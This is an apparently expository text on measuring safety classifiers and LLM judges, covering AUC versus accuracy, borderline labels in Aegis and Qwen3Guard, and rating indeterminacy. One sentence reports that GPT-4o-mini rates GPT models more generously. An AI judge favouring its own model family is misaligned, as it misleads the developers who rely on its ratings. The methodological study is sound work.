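Picking the riskier of two items, which AUC measures, is easier than giving a correct verdict on one, which accuracy measures. An AUC of 0.86 corresponds to a best accuracy of 0.78. Barrios and Barrios (2026) put the expected gap at about 8 percentage points for AUCs between 0.77 and 0.90 in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*

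The study tested 14 open multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on six benchmarks of situational safety, where the danger often depends on the scene. For example, a question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless if the person asking is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are standing on the track. Each model's score was the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe", and its verdict was "unsafe" when the probability of "unsafe" exceeded 50%.

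On the benchmark HoliSafe, LLaVA-1.6-7B had the highest AUC of the 14 models, 0.890, but a balanced accuracy of only 65.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items. Molmo2-O-7B had a slightly lower AUC, 0.874, and the highest balanced accuracy, 78.3%. Under the normal-curve assumption, the best balanced accuracies possible with these AUCs are about 81% for LLaVA and 79% for Molmo. By this estimate, LLaVA loses around 15 points because its threshold is badly placed, and Molmo loses less than one. LLaVA has the same fault as A, and a developer who could set a new threshold might still prefer it.

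Barrios and Barrios measure the loss directly on benchmarks that pair a safe scene with an unsafe one. The table shows their results, in percent, for two models on the 600 pairs of MSSBench chat.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the unsafe scene scored higher | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| AUC over all safe and unsafe scenes | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Accuracy at the best single threshold | 79.0 | 79.1 |
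| Accuracy at the model's own threshold | 69.8 | 72.8 |

A better threshold could recover the points lost between the last two rows, about 9 for Qwen and 6 for LFM, but finding it takes labelled data. The size of this loss also depends on how the instruction is worded, and across three rewordings of the prompt, Qwen's loss ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points. The drop of about 7 points between the second and third rows comes from overlap between safe and unsafe scores, and it is close to what the normal curves predict.

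The small drop between the first two rows has a different cause. A model may score both scenes of one pair high and both scenes of another pair low, and still order each pair correctly. AUC compares scenes across pairs, so these differences in level lower it, whereas an offset shared by all the items would leave it unchanged.

Barrios and Barrios measured the effect of such local offsets on VSCBench, a benchmark with three safe and three unsafe images for every query. They subtracted the average score of a query's six images from each image's score, which raised the average AUC of the 14 models from 0.749 to 0.834. When they first shuffled the images across queries, the AUC reached only 0.765, so most of the gain came from grouping the images by query. The method needs both safe and unsafe images for each query, which an operator can't count on having.

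A high AUC is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it isn't asked to judge safety. Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B answered the requests from 150 of the MSSBench pairs with no safety instruction, and three other models judged whether each answer warned of a risk. Qwen warned about 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, while LFM warned about roughly a quarter of each. Both models had scored the unsafe scene higher than the safe one in at least 92% of these pairs.

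### What cancels when scorers compare models

A developer who wants to know which of two models is safer can tolerate a judge that is too strict, as long as it is equally strict with both. If the models' true average scores are m₁ and m₂ and the judge adds b to each, the measured difference is (m₁ + b) − (m₂ + b) = m₁ − m₂.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models when no labelled test set exists for a language or sector. One model, the auditor, questions the model under test over several turns. A judge then rates the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The tool averages these ratings and rescales the result to a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer.

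Gautam and colleagues varied all three models and measured partial η², the share of the variance a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these shares need not add up to 1). The more capable judges often disagreed on the exact rating, but mostly by one level, and they seldom disagreed on whether a failure was critical. Gautam and colleagues conclude that most of the judge's share is a consistent shift in ratings, which cancels when they compare models. The pattern supports this, but they did not measure how much of the share is a shift and how much is disagreement about order.

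The cancellation also fails when a judge treats models differently. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini rates GPT models more generously, and that bias would remain in the difference. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel either. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safer models' scores fell towards the bottom of the scale, and the differences between them shrank sharply. Mild compression like A's preserves the order of models, but compression against the end of a scale can destroy it.

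An offset that varies between the things being ranked can change their order, as happened with one of the jailbreak evaluators tested by Souly and colleagues. This evaluator searched for refusal phrases, and its scores were far too high on average. If it had overrated every jailbreak method equally, it would still have ranked the methods correctly, but its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.394. The paper's other experiments suggest this happened because jailbreaks that were better at preventing refusals tended to make the model's answers worse, while the evaluator gave full marks to any answer without a refusal, regardless of its quality.

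A judge can also rank models correctly and still be unfit for identifying dangerous replies. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5's ratings as the reference and counted how often a smaller judge gave "low" or "pass" to a case that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of cases, and judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10%. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in 4%. They therefore reject rank correlation as the test for choosing a judge. Because their reference is another model, the 10% could include cases in which GPT-5 was wrong.

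The same problem affects averages over a model's replies. In a test on 36 Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored 6.0 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 of the same size and had fewer critical failures overall. On the scenarios about language, the two had similar average scores, but Borealis's critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher. An agency that cared most about the worst replies could reasonably choose Gemma 3 for such scenarios.

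### High agreement with people, poor order within a prompt

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 20 harmfulness scorers only by how they rank replies. Each harmful prompt comes with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Of the harmless replies, three are safe (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three are about something else, and two are useless (one repeats the prompt, and the other agrees to help but gives no content).

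A scorer earns points for each prompt as follows:

1. Take its lowest score for any of the four harmful replies.
2. If this is higher than its scores for all three safe replies, award half a point. Otherwise award nothing.
3. If it is also higher than the scores for all the irrelevant and useless replies, award the other half. If it ties with the highest of them, award a quarter.

The final score is the average over prompts. Yang and colleagues also report how often four classifiers agreed with human verdicts on a different dataset, the HarmBench validation set.

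| Classifier | Order score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 0.613 | 74.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.436 | 82.5% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 0.392 | 80.6% |
| HarmClassifier (their own) | 0.896 | 82.9% |

GPTFuzzer scores much higher than HarmBench on order but much lower on agreement. The two columns are on different scales because the order score depends on the worst of four replies. HarmBench's classifier scored all four harmful replies above the refusal for 57.7% of prompts. If it never flagged refusals and its misses were independent, it would need to catch only 87% of harmful replies to reach that figure, since 0.87⁴ is about 0.57. The same classifier can therefore have an agreement of 82.5% and an order score of 0.436.

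The scale doesn't explain why GPTFuzzer and HarmBench swap ranks. One possible reason is that HarmBench often passed harmful content as safe when it was presented as a negative example for education, and one such mistake among a prompt's four replies makes the whole prompt count as wrong. Another is that HarmBench's classifier may suit HarmBench's own validation set. The comparison changes both the measure and the dataset, so it can't show which reason matters more.

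Replies that agree to help and then stop are a clear case of misordering. The judge prompt from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, tells the LLM to count such replies as safe, yet GPT-4o gave them an average of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a promise of a guide to stealing a neighbour's puppy scored 1.0, while a reply that described actual methods scored 0.667. If a test set contains few replies that only promise help, this weakness will hardly affect accuracy.

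The best existing scorer on this benchmark was ROUGE-1 recall, at 0.823, ahead of all the LLM judges. It measures how many of the words in a reference harmful reply also appear in the reply under test. An empty promise shares few of those words, so ROUGE-1 recall does well on such replies. But the benchmark only compares scores for replies to the same prompt. It doesn't test whether a ROUGE score of 0.4 means the same for a question about bombs as for one about fraud, so a high order score isn't evidence that one threshold would work for both.

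*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human verdicts on 400 replies. HarmBench's classifier had an F1 of 88.5% and the JailbreakBench judge 81.2%. Yang and colleagues found the reverse when they measured how well the two scorers order replies, with 0.436 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.730 for the JailbreakBench judge. Part of this disagreement may come from how the two teams ran the JailbreakBench judge. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three yes-or-no verdicts on each reply and averaged them, which gave the judge four possible scores instead of two and so reduced ties. Mu used a Qwen model instead of GPT-4o.

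Mu's second dataset has 330 replies, of which 73 are successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on it, but an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have been 78% accurate. The judge's precision was 64.7% and its F1 was 69.6%. These figures imply that it flagged about 85 replies, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 successes.

These errors matter far more for some uses than for others. An estimate of the attack success rate would be only slightly off, at 26% instead of the true 22%, because the 30 false alarms and 18 misses largely cancel out. But if someone used the same labels to collect successful jailbreaks for study, more than a third of the collection would be failed attempts.

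### Small reversals and unlike coefficients

Some reversals are too small to need an explanation. Souly and colleagues built two versions of their StrongREJECT evaluator, one that prompts an LLM with a rubric and one that is a small model trained on the rubric version's scores. The rubric version had the lower MAE (0.077 against 0.084), and the trained version had the higher rank correlation (0.900 against 0.846).

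MAE averages errors over single replies, whereas the rank correlation compares the order of whole jailbreak methods used against one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With only 17 methods in the study, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.94 around a correlation of 0.846. The MAEs have margins of about 0.01 each, so their intervals also overlap, and neither version has a secure lead on either measure.

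Testing scorers on how they rank methods also hides the coarseness of yes-or-no verdicts, because averaging many verdicts gives each method a finely graded score. This is why HarmBench's classifier had a rank correlation of 0.819 in this test, close to StrongREJECT's. Yang and colleagues test how scorers distinguish between two replies to the same prompt, where the classifier cannot make such fine distinctions.

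Testing the third cause, small errors next to the cut, requires graded scores and binary verdicts on the same items. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, Li and Song (2027) collected both for 200 replies to jailbreak attacks, 50 from each of four models. Three experts scored how harmful each reply was and separately decided whether the attack had succeeded. The table shows how well the two best LLM judges agreed with the experts.

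| Judge | Pearson's r, harm scores | Cohen's kappa, verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Both measures rank the judges in the same order. If one judge had made many more small errors near the experts' cutoff, it could have had the higher r but the lower kappa. The matching order is only weak evidence that such errors were unimportant, because differences of 0.03 and 0.02 on 200 replies could easily be due to chance.

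Kappa excludes the agreement expected by chance, so the lower values in its column don't mean that the judges were worse at verdicts than at scores. Suppose a judge's scores and the experts' scores are jointly normal with an r of 0.85, and each side calls the upper half of the replies successful attacks. Their verdicts would match 82% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.65. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.73 is higher than in this example.

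A kappa of 0.73 corresponds to more than 73% agreement. If the judge and experts both called half the replies successful, their verdicts would match on about 87% of them, rising to 95% if both called only one in ten successful.

Li and Song also report intraclass correlations of 0.93 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for Claude-3.5. These measure how consistently each judge scored over three runs. They should not be read as even better agreement, because a judge that made the same mistake every time would score just as well.

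## Assigning borderline labels to a side, to a third class or to a distribution

Whether scorer B or C has the higher accuracy depends on items 5 and 6, the two borderline items in the ten-item dataset. Some researchers drop such items before testing. Those who keep them can assign them to the safe or the unsafe side, put them in a third class, or keep the full distribution of the raters' answers. The table shows the accuracy of the three scorers under the treatments that produce a single verdict per item. The decision threshold is 0.5 when there are two classes, and a score from 0.4 to 0.6 means "borderline" when there are three.

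| Treatment of items 5 and 6 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes to its nearer side | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Both count as unsafe | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Both count as safe | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Both form a third class | 40% | 60% | 100% |

If both items are put on the same side, B and C do equally well, because each scorer misjudges exactly one of them. With a third class, C does far better than B, because C's swap falls within one class and no longer counts, while B gives four items the wrong verdict.

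### Aegis and the two readings of "needs caution"

NVIDIA built Aegis, a collection of about 26,500 conversations between people and LLMs, to train and test guard models. Annotators could mark a text as safe, assign it to risk categories such as violence or harassment, or choose "needs caution" if it was ambiguous (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS*). About 13% of the labels are "needs caution". The label exists so that a system does not have to block every ambiguous text. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (the defensive reading) or as safe (the permissive reading).

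Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of Meta's guard model Llama Guard on each reading of the borderline labels. They tested both versions on Aegis and on two outside benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation dataset and ToxicChat, which contains conversations with the chatbot Vicuna.

| Test set | Precision-recall area, defensive | Precision-recall area, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
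| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The precision-recall areas are almost identical on every test set, so the two versions probably rank the texts about equally well. Their F1 scores differ by up to nine points, and which version scores higher depends on the test set. F1 depends on the verdicts, so the training labels seem mainly to have shifted the decision threshold. A developer who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that one version recognises harm better.

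The reading of the test labels can produce a gap of this size by itself. The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous texts. Suppose a perfect permissive model flags the 639 unsafe texts and nothing else. If the reference counts the ambiguous texts as unsafe, the model misses 148 of 787. Since F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flagged and all unsafe texts,

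F1 = (2 × 639)/(639 + 787) = 0.90.

A perfect defensive model tested against permissive labels also scores 0.90, because it raises 148 false alarms instead of missing 148 texts. Each model would score 1.00 against labels that follow its own rule. A ten-point difference can therefore arise simply because the model and the reference labels follow different rules for one text in eight.

Always assigning borderline labels to the same side is still sensible when a written policy requires it. The operator has to block an ambiguous text or let it through, and a test that applies the same rule measures the errors the operator will see. *SafeAtlas-VL* defensively counts its middle level, "boundary uncertain", as unsafe. But a benchmark that many developers share has no single operator, so it should report results both with borderline items counted as safe and with them counted as unsafe.

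### How Aegis 2.0 returns to two classes

The later dataset *AEGIS2.0* has 34,248 samples and again offers annotators the "needs caution" option. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) repeat that an operator can interpret this label as safe or unsafe. They then label each prompt by the annotators' majority vote between safe and unsafe.

When annotators can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "needs caution", a majority vote between two classes needs a rule for "needs caution". If one annotator gives each answer, the vote comes out unsafe when the researcher counts "needs caution" as unsafe, safe when it counts as safe, and tied when it is ignored. With only about three annotations per item, a single ambiguous answer can settle the label, and the binary result looks the same as a unanimous one.

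Replies go through another step because the annotators judged whole conversations, which could be unsafe due to the user's request even if the model refused it. If the human vote is "safe", the reply keeps that label. If it is "unsafe", three LLMs judge the reply and their majority decides. The LLMs can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so this step has no ambiguous verdict either.

Ghosh and colleagues use the binary labels to train a guard model, for which they are convenient. But a developer who has only those labels can no longer switch between a defensive and a permissive reading. Keeping the original answers alongside the binary labels would preserve that choice with almost no extra effort.

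### How Qwen3Guard learned a "controversial" class

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, outputs a third class, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines this as content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. Few texts in the training data had this label, so the team had to find the controversial ones.

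An early experiment suggested a method. Doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive, and some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. A text whose verdict changes with the training mix is presumably near the boundary. The team used this effect as follows:

1. Divide the training data into two halves.
2. Train two models on the first half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model is stricter than the other. Use a validation set to choose the proportions.
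3. Run both models on the second half. Where their verdicts conflict, label the text "controversial".
4. Exchange the halves and repeat, so that no model labels the texts it learned from.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped correct annotation errors. According to the description of step 2, extra safe examples produced the stricter model, which contradicts the early experiment's finding that they make a model more permissive. The method needs only a difference in strictness, so the contradiction is a bigger problem for reproducing the method than for the idea behind it.

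The procedure finds texts on which the two models disagree, which is not quite what the definition describes. The models could disagree about the lock reply because its harm is moderate, about the joke because the training labels for similar jokes conflict, or about a clear text because its style was rare in their training data. They could also agree with high confidence about a text that divides people. The label is therefore indirect evidence of human disagreement.

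### Strict mode, loose mode and the average of 90.0

The public benchmarks label every text as safe or unsafe, so computing F1 requires reducing Qwen3Guard's three verdicts to two. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The modes work like two decision thresholds, since they change Qwen3Guard's verdicts but not the benchmarks' labels. Aegis's two readings, by contrast, can change the reference labels.

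The table gives F1, in percent, for the eight-billion-parameter version on English prompts. PolyGuard is a competing guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" here. The averages for the two modes are unweighted means of the seven rows.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
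| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for this model, three points above PolyGuard, using the better mode on each benchmark. With either mode used throughout, the model would score slightly below PolyGuard, so its lead on English prompts depends entirely on changing modes between benchmarks.

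There is a good argument for changing the mode between benchmarks, because they follow different policies and no single rule for borderline prompts can match all of them. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark authors accept a risky prompt because the model may still answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the model. An operator has one policy and can choose the mode that fits it, so averaging one mode over seven policies describes a situation that few operators face.

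The results support this explanation. The entire gain over strict mode comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the team describes as having more permissive labels. Loose mode is 13.9 and 12.5 points better on them, respectively. All three sizes of Qwen3Guard do better in loose mode on these two benchmarks and in strict mode on the other five. This consistency would be surprising if chance determined which mode did better, although the three models were trained on the same data and tested on the same items.

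The objection is that the team chose the mode by looking at the test results. Taking the higher of two scores on every benchmark can never lower the average, so a second mode looks useful even if it only adds noise. PolyGuard had only one score per benchmark. A different threshold might have raised its F1 on the permissive benchmarks too, since the permissive version of Llama Guard did better than the defensive version on both of them.

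The team's own test of the "controversial" label has the same weakness. It compared two versions of the four-billion-parameter model, before the step that corrected annotation errors. The version trained without the label had an average F1 of 85.8 on the English prompts. The version trained with it averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 when the better mode was chosen for each benchmark. So the label did not raise the average in either mode. It gave useful control over strictness, but an ordinary model with two decision thresholds might give the same control.

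In a fairer comparison, the evaluator would choose the mode before seeing the test results, either by reading each benchmark's guidelines or by choosing it on one part of the benchmark and reporting F1 on the rest. The same adjustment would be allowed for every rival's threshold. If the evaluator had used the guidelines to choose loose mode for the two permissive benchmarks and strict mode for the others, the average would still be 90.0, and the objection about hindsight would no longer apply.

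The choice of mode matters much less for replies than for prompts. On seven English reply benchmarks, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode and 83.9 when the better mode is chosen for each benchmark. The strongest rival, WildGuard, averages 79.9. Qwen3Guard therefore leads on English replies in either mode, which makes this lead more reliable than its lead on English prompts.

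The choice of mode can also matter more in one language than in another. On the English prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 falls from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode. On the Arabic prompts it falls from 88.4 to 43.5, probably because the model labels many more of the harmful prompts "controversial". An operator who chose loose mode after testing in English could miss far more harmful prompts in Arabic than expected.

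### When the distribution favours a different scorer

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. Using soft labels instead of majority labels can reverse the ranking of two scorers, even with the same error measure. Suppose ten raters judge each of four replies, and two further scorers, G and H, estimate the share of raters who call each reply unsafe.

| Reply | Share calling it unsafe | Majority label | Scorer G | Scorer H |
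|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

| Measure | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels, threshold 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| Mean squared error against majority labels | 0.0025 | 0.169 |
| Mean squared error against shares | 0.0925 | 0.006 |

G scores better against the majority labels because it is on the right side of 0.5 every time, but it scores worse than H against the vote shares because it is almost certain about replies that divide the raters six to four. Switching from accuracy to squared error does not help H if the reference is still a majority label, since a six-to-four vote then counts the same as a unanimous one.

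Which scorer is better depends on how the operator uses it. G reproduces the majority decision without errors, while H lets reply 2 through. But an operator who wants to block anything that at least 30% of people consider unsafe needs to block replies 1, 2 and 3. With a threshold of 0.3, H blocks exactly these three and G misses reply 3.

Researchers sometimes object that a share from three or four raters is too noisy to be a target. Squared error deals with this noise fairly well. If the true share is p, n randomly chosen raters judge the item and the scorer answers s, the expected squared error against the observed share is

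(s − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term, the variance of the observed share, raises every scorer's error by the same amount. It therefore does not favour any scorer, although a reliable comparison needs many items. Even a perfect scorer would have an error of 0.06 on items with p = 0.6 and four raters, so interpreting the size of the error requires knowing the number of raters.

Majority labels are also noisy, but the noise is not visible in them. When 60% of people would call a reply unsafe, three randomly chosen raters have a 35% chance of producing a "safe" majority. Across many such replies, about a third of the labels would contradict the view of most people, and these "safe" labels would look the same as those on clearly harmless replies.

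### When one rater accepts more than one answer

Vote shares describe disagreement between raters, but they assume that each rater has one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what they call rating indeterminacy, where the same rater finds several answers to an item reasonable. This can happen because the text lacks context or because the instructions define a word such as "toxic" too loosely.

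Most annotation forms use forced choice, where the rater must select one answer. The alternative is a response set, where the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. A rater answering a yes-or-no question about toxicity can then tick "toxic", "not toxic" or both.

For a given comment, 20% of raters might tick only "toxic", 50% only "not toxic" and 30% both. If the raters who accept both answers choose at random when forced to pick one, they split evenly, and the forced-choice result is 35% "toxic" and 65% "not toxic". In the response sets, 50% of raters include "toxic" and 80% include "not toxic". These shares add up to more than 100% because the raters who tick both are counted in each.

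Guerdan and colleagues compare four ways to turn such answers into a reference label, each with its own agreement measures.

| Answers collected | Reference label | Values for "toxic" and "not toxic" | Agreement measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Most common answer | 0 and 1 | Hit rate, Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Forced choice | Shares of answers | 0.35 and 0.65 | KL and JS divergence, cross-entropy, MSE |
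| Response sets | Every answer that at least half the raters accept | 1 and 1 | Coverage, a measure for sets of answers |
| Response sets | Share of raters who accept each answer | 0.50 and 0.80 | MSE |

Hit rate is the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches that of the human raters. Unlike kappa and alpha, it does not correct for chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) finds that people who validate LLM judges still rely on this kind of exact match, and that it overstates how well judges can tell items apart.

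The other forced-choice measures compare the whole distribution of human answers with the judge's. KL divergence is the sum of h log(h/j) over all possible answers, where h is the share of human raters who give an answer and j is the share of the judge's answers that match it. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and becomes very large when the judge almost never gives an answer that people often choose. JS divergence is related but stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the human answers.

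### What forced choice cannot recover

Forced choice loses information before anyone counts the votes. The same 35% who answer "toxic" could come from very different groups of raters:

- 35% accept only "toxic" and 65% accept only "not toxic". In this group, 35% consider "toxic" reasonable.
- 30% accept only "not toxic" and 70% accept both, choosing at random when forced. In this group, 70% consider "toxic" reasonable.

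An operator who blocks a comment when at least half the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would let it through in the first case and block it in the second. The forced-choice data are the same in both cases, so adding raters would not distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal which answers each rater considers reasonable only if the task offers a separate option for every combination of answers. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it includes a "maybe" option and raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

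For a yes-or-no question, one number determines the missing information. Let β be the chance that a rater who was forced to choose and answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Everyone who answered "toxic" accepts that answer, so

share accepting "toxic" = share answering "toxic" + β × share answering "not toxic".

For the comment with the 35% to 65% result, β is 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, which gives 0.35 + 0.23 × 0.65 = 0.50. For the two groups listed above, β is 0 and about 0.54.

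People and LLM judges can have different values of β, in which case relying on forced-choice results may lead to choosing the wrong judge. Suppose judge A's response sets for this comment match those of the human raters exactly, but it always answers "toxic" when it accepts both options. Its forced-choice result is 50% "toxic", compared with 35% for the humans. Judge B never accepts both options and answers "toxic" 35% of the time, so every forced-choice measure of the distributions ranks it first, with zero error. Yet only 35% of judge B's answers accept "toxic", so using them under the operator's rule would let through a comment that would be blocked based on the human answers.

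### How much worse the selected judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They used each agreement measure to choose a judge, then checked how well that judge performed on two practical tasks. In content filtering, they counted how often the judge and the human raters agreed on whether to block an item. In prevalence estimation, they compared the share of items that the judge rated as having a property, such as toxicity, with the share that the raters did.

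Judges selected by the usual forced-choice methods performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. This figure depends on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only the raters' forced choices, so the researchers constructed response sets from them using different values of β. The LLM judges answered both kinds of question, so the researchers could estimate the judges' values directly.

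The experiments used the same human β for every item within a task. This is a strong simplification, since people are more likely to accept both answers for an ambiguous joke than for an open threat. The experiments show that forced choice can select a poor judge, but not how often this happens with real human response sets.

The judges varied enough to make the problem plausible. An August 2025 version of the study, with eight LLMs, reports β values from 0.1 to 0.53 on one task, which asked whether summaries were fluent. Choosing a judge for that task by one KL-based measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the proportion of summaries that were fluent. That choice added 0.28 to the error in the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

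In that version, comparing distributions worked best when only forced choices were available. KL divergence from the human answers to the judge's worked almost as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on the most common answer did worse even at small values of β. The researchers also found that about 100 items with both kinds of human answer would be enough to estimate β and correct the rest of a dataset. A team with existing yes-or-no labels could therefore keep them and ask its raters to revisit a small sample.

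The framework covers questions with a fixed list of answers, including ordered levels, but not continuous scores from 0 to 100. Raters may also take longer to give response sets when there are many options.

### Matching the treatment to the reason for the label

The lock reply, the joke and the coke reply were all labelled 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they need different treatments. Everyone found the lock reply moderately harmful, so adding raters would not settle whether the policy forbids moderate harm. If the policy is clear, a fixed assignment suits this reply. If the scorer will serve operators with different policies, strict and loose results show what each operator can expect. Measures that use graded labels can keep the 0.5.

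When raters split evenly over a joke, the distribution of their labels is the best reference, because a binary label would assign the joke to one side. If each rater accepts only one answer, making them choose one loses no information, and squared error or KL divergence against the share of raters who chose each label works well. Whether a score of 0.5 should mean that half the raters object is a question of calibration.

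The coke reply needs a third class, because the raters lacked the context to judge it and a vote share would only record their guesses. Counting "needs more context" as the correct verdict rewards a scorer that recognises that context is missing, and an operator can still block such replies where a mistake would be dangerous. Aegis's "needs caution" label has a similar meaning. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label also covers disagreement between applications, so it would put the joke in the same class as the coke reply.

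Response sets separate the joke from the coke reply, because each rater ticks one answer for the joke and both for the coke reply. They may not separate the coke reply from the lock reply. If the instructions don't specify whether moderate harm counts as unsafe, raters could reasonably tick both answers for the lock reply too. To tell the two replies apart, the annotation form has to include a question asking raters who tick both answers whether they are missing a clearer definition, which would settle the lock reply, or another line of the conversation, which would settle the coke reply.

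## Dropping borderline items before computing binary metrics

A researcher can delete borderline items from the test set instead of labelling them safe or unsafe. The remaining items are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so the exact label cutoff no longer matters. The scorer's results usually improve as well, because the deleted items tend to be the ones it gets wrong.

In the ten-item dataset, the researcher would delete items 5 and 6, whose labels are 0.45 and 0.55. The table compares the results before and after the deletion, with the label cut and the decision threshold both at 0.5.

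| Measure | Items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| AUC | eight clear ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | all ten | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy | eight clear ones | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| MAE | all ten | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| MAE | eight clear ones | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

After the borderline items are dropped, AUC no longer distinguishes the three scorers and accuracy no longer distinguishes B from C, though their MAEs still differ widely. A's MAE does not change because its absolute errors on the two borderline items average 0.25, the same as on the other items.

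Deleting the borderline items also makes a sweep over label cuts useless, because it removes the items whose class depends on the cut. With all ten items, B's AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.83 when the cut moves from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6. With the remaining eight, every cut between 0.20 and 0.80 gives the same two classes, so B's AUC is 1.00 at all of them and looks stable.

### Which pairs disappear

AUC is a count of pairs, each with one unsafe and one safe item, so the effect of exclusion depends on which pairs the researcher loses. Suppose a share b of each class is borderline. A random pair consists of two clear items with probability (1 − b)², one clear and one borderline item with probability 2b(1 − b), and two borderline items with probability b². The AUC over the full test set is the average of the AUCs on these groups of pairs, weighted by their size:

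full AUC = (1 − b)² × AUC(clear–clear) + 2b(1 − b) × AUC(clear–borderline) + b² × AUC(borderline–borderline).

Deleting the borderline items leaves only clear–clear pairs, so the reported AUC covers only those. If a scorer has an AUC of 0.98 on clear–clear pairs, 0.80 on clear–borderline pairs and 0.55 on borderline–borderline pairs, the reported AUC is 0.98.

| Borderline share of each class | Clear–clear pairs | Clear–borderline pairs | Borderline–borderline pairs | Full AUC | Reported AUC |
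|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.905 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Deleting the 20% of items that are borderline deletes 36% of the pairs. Most of the gap between 0.905 and 0.98 comes from clear–borderline pairs, which are eight times as common as borderline–borderline ones. Exclusion therefore inflates a scorer's AUC if the scorer has some trouble telling a borderline item from a clear one of the other class, even if it ranks pairs of borderline items better than chance.

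If the borderline share is u among unsafe items and v among safe ones, the weights are (1 − u)(1 − v) for pairs with no borderline item, u(1 − v) + v(1 − u) for pairs with one, and uv for pairs with two. Scorer C has one borderline item among five in each class, so its 25 pairs divide into 16, eight and one. It gets only the borderline–borderline pair wrong, so its full AUC is 24/25.

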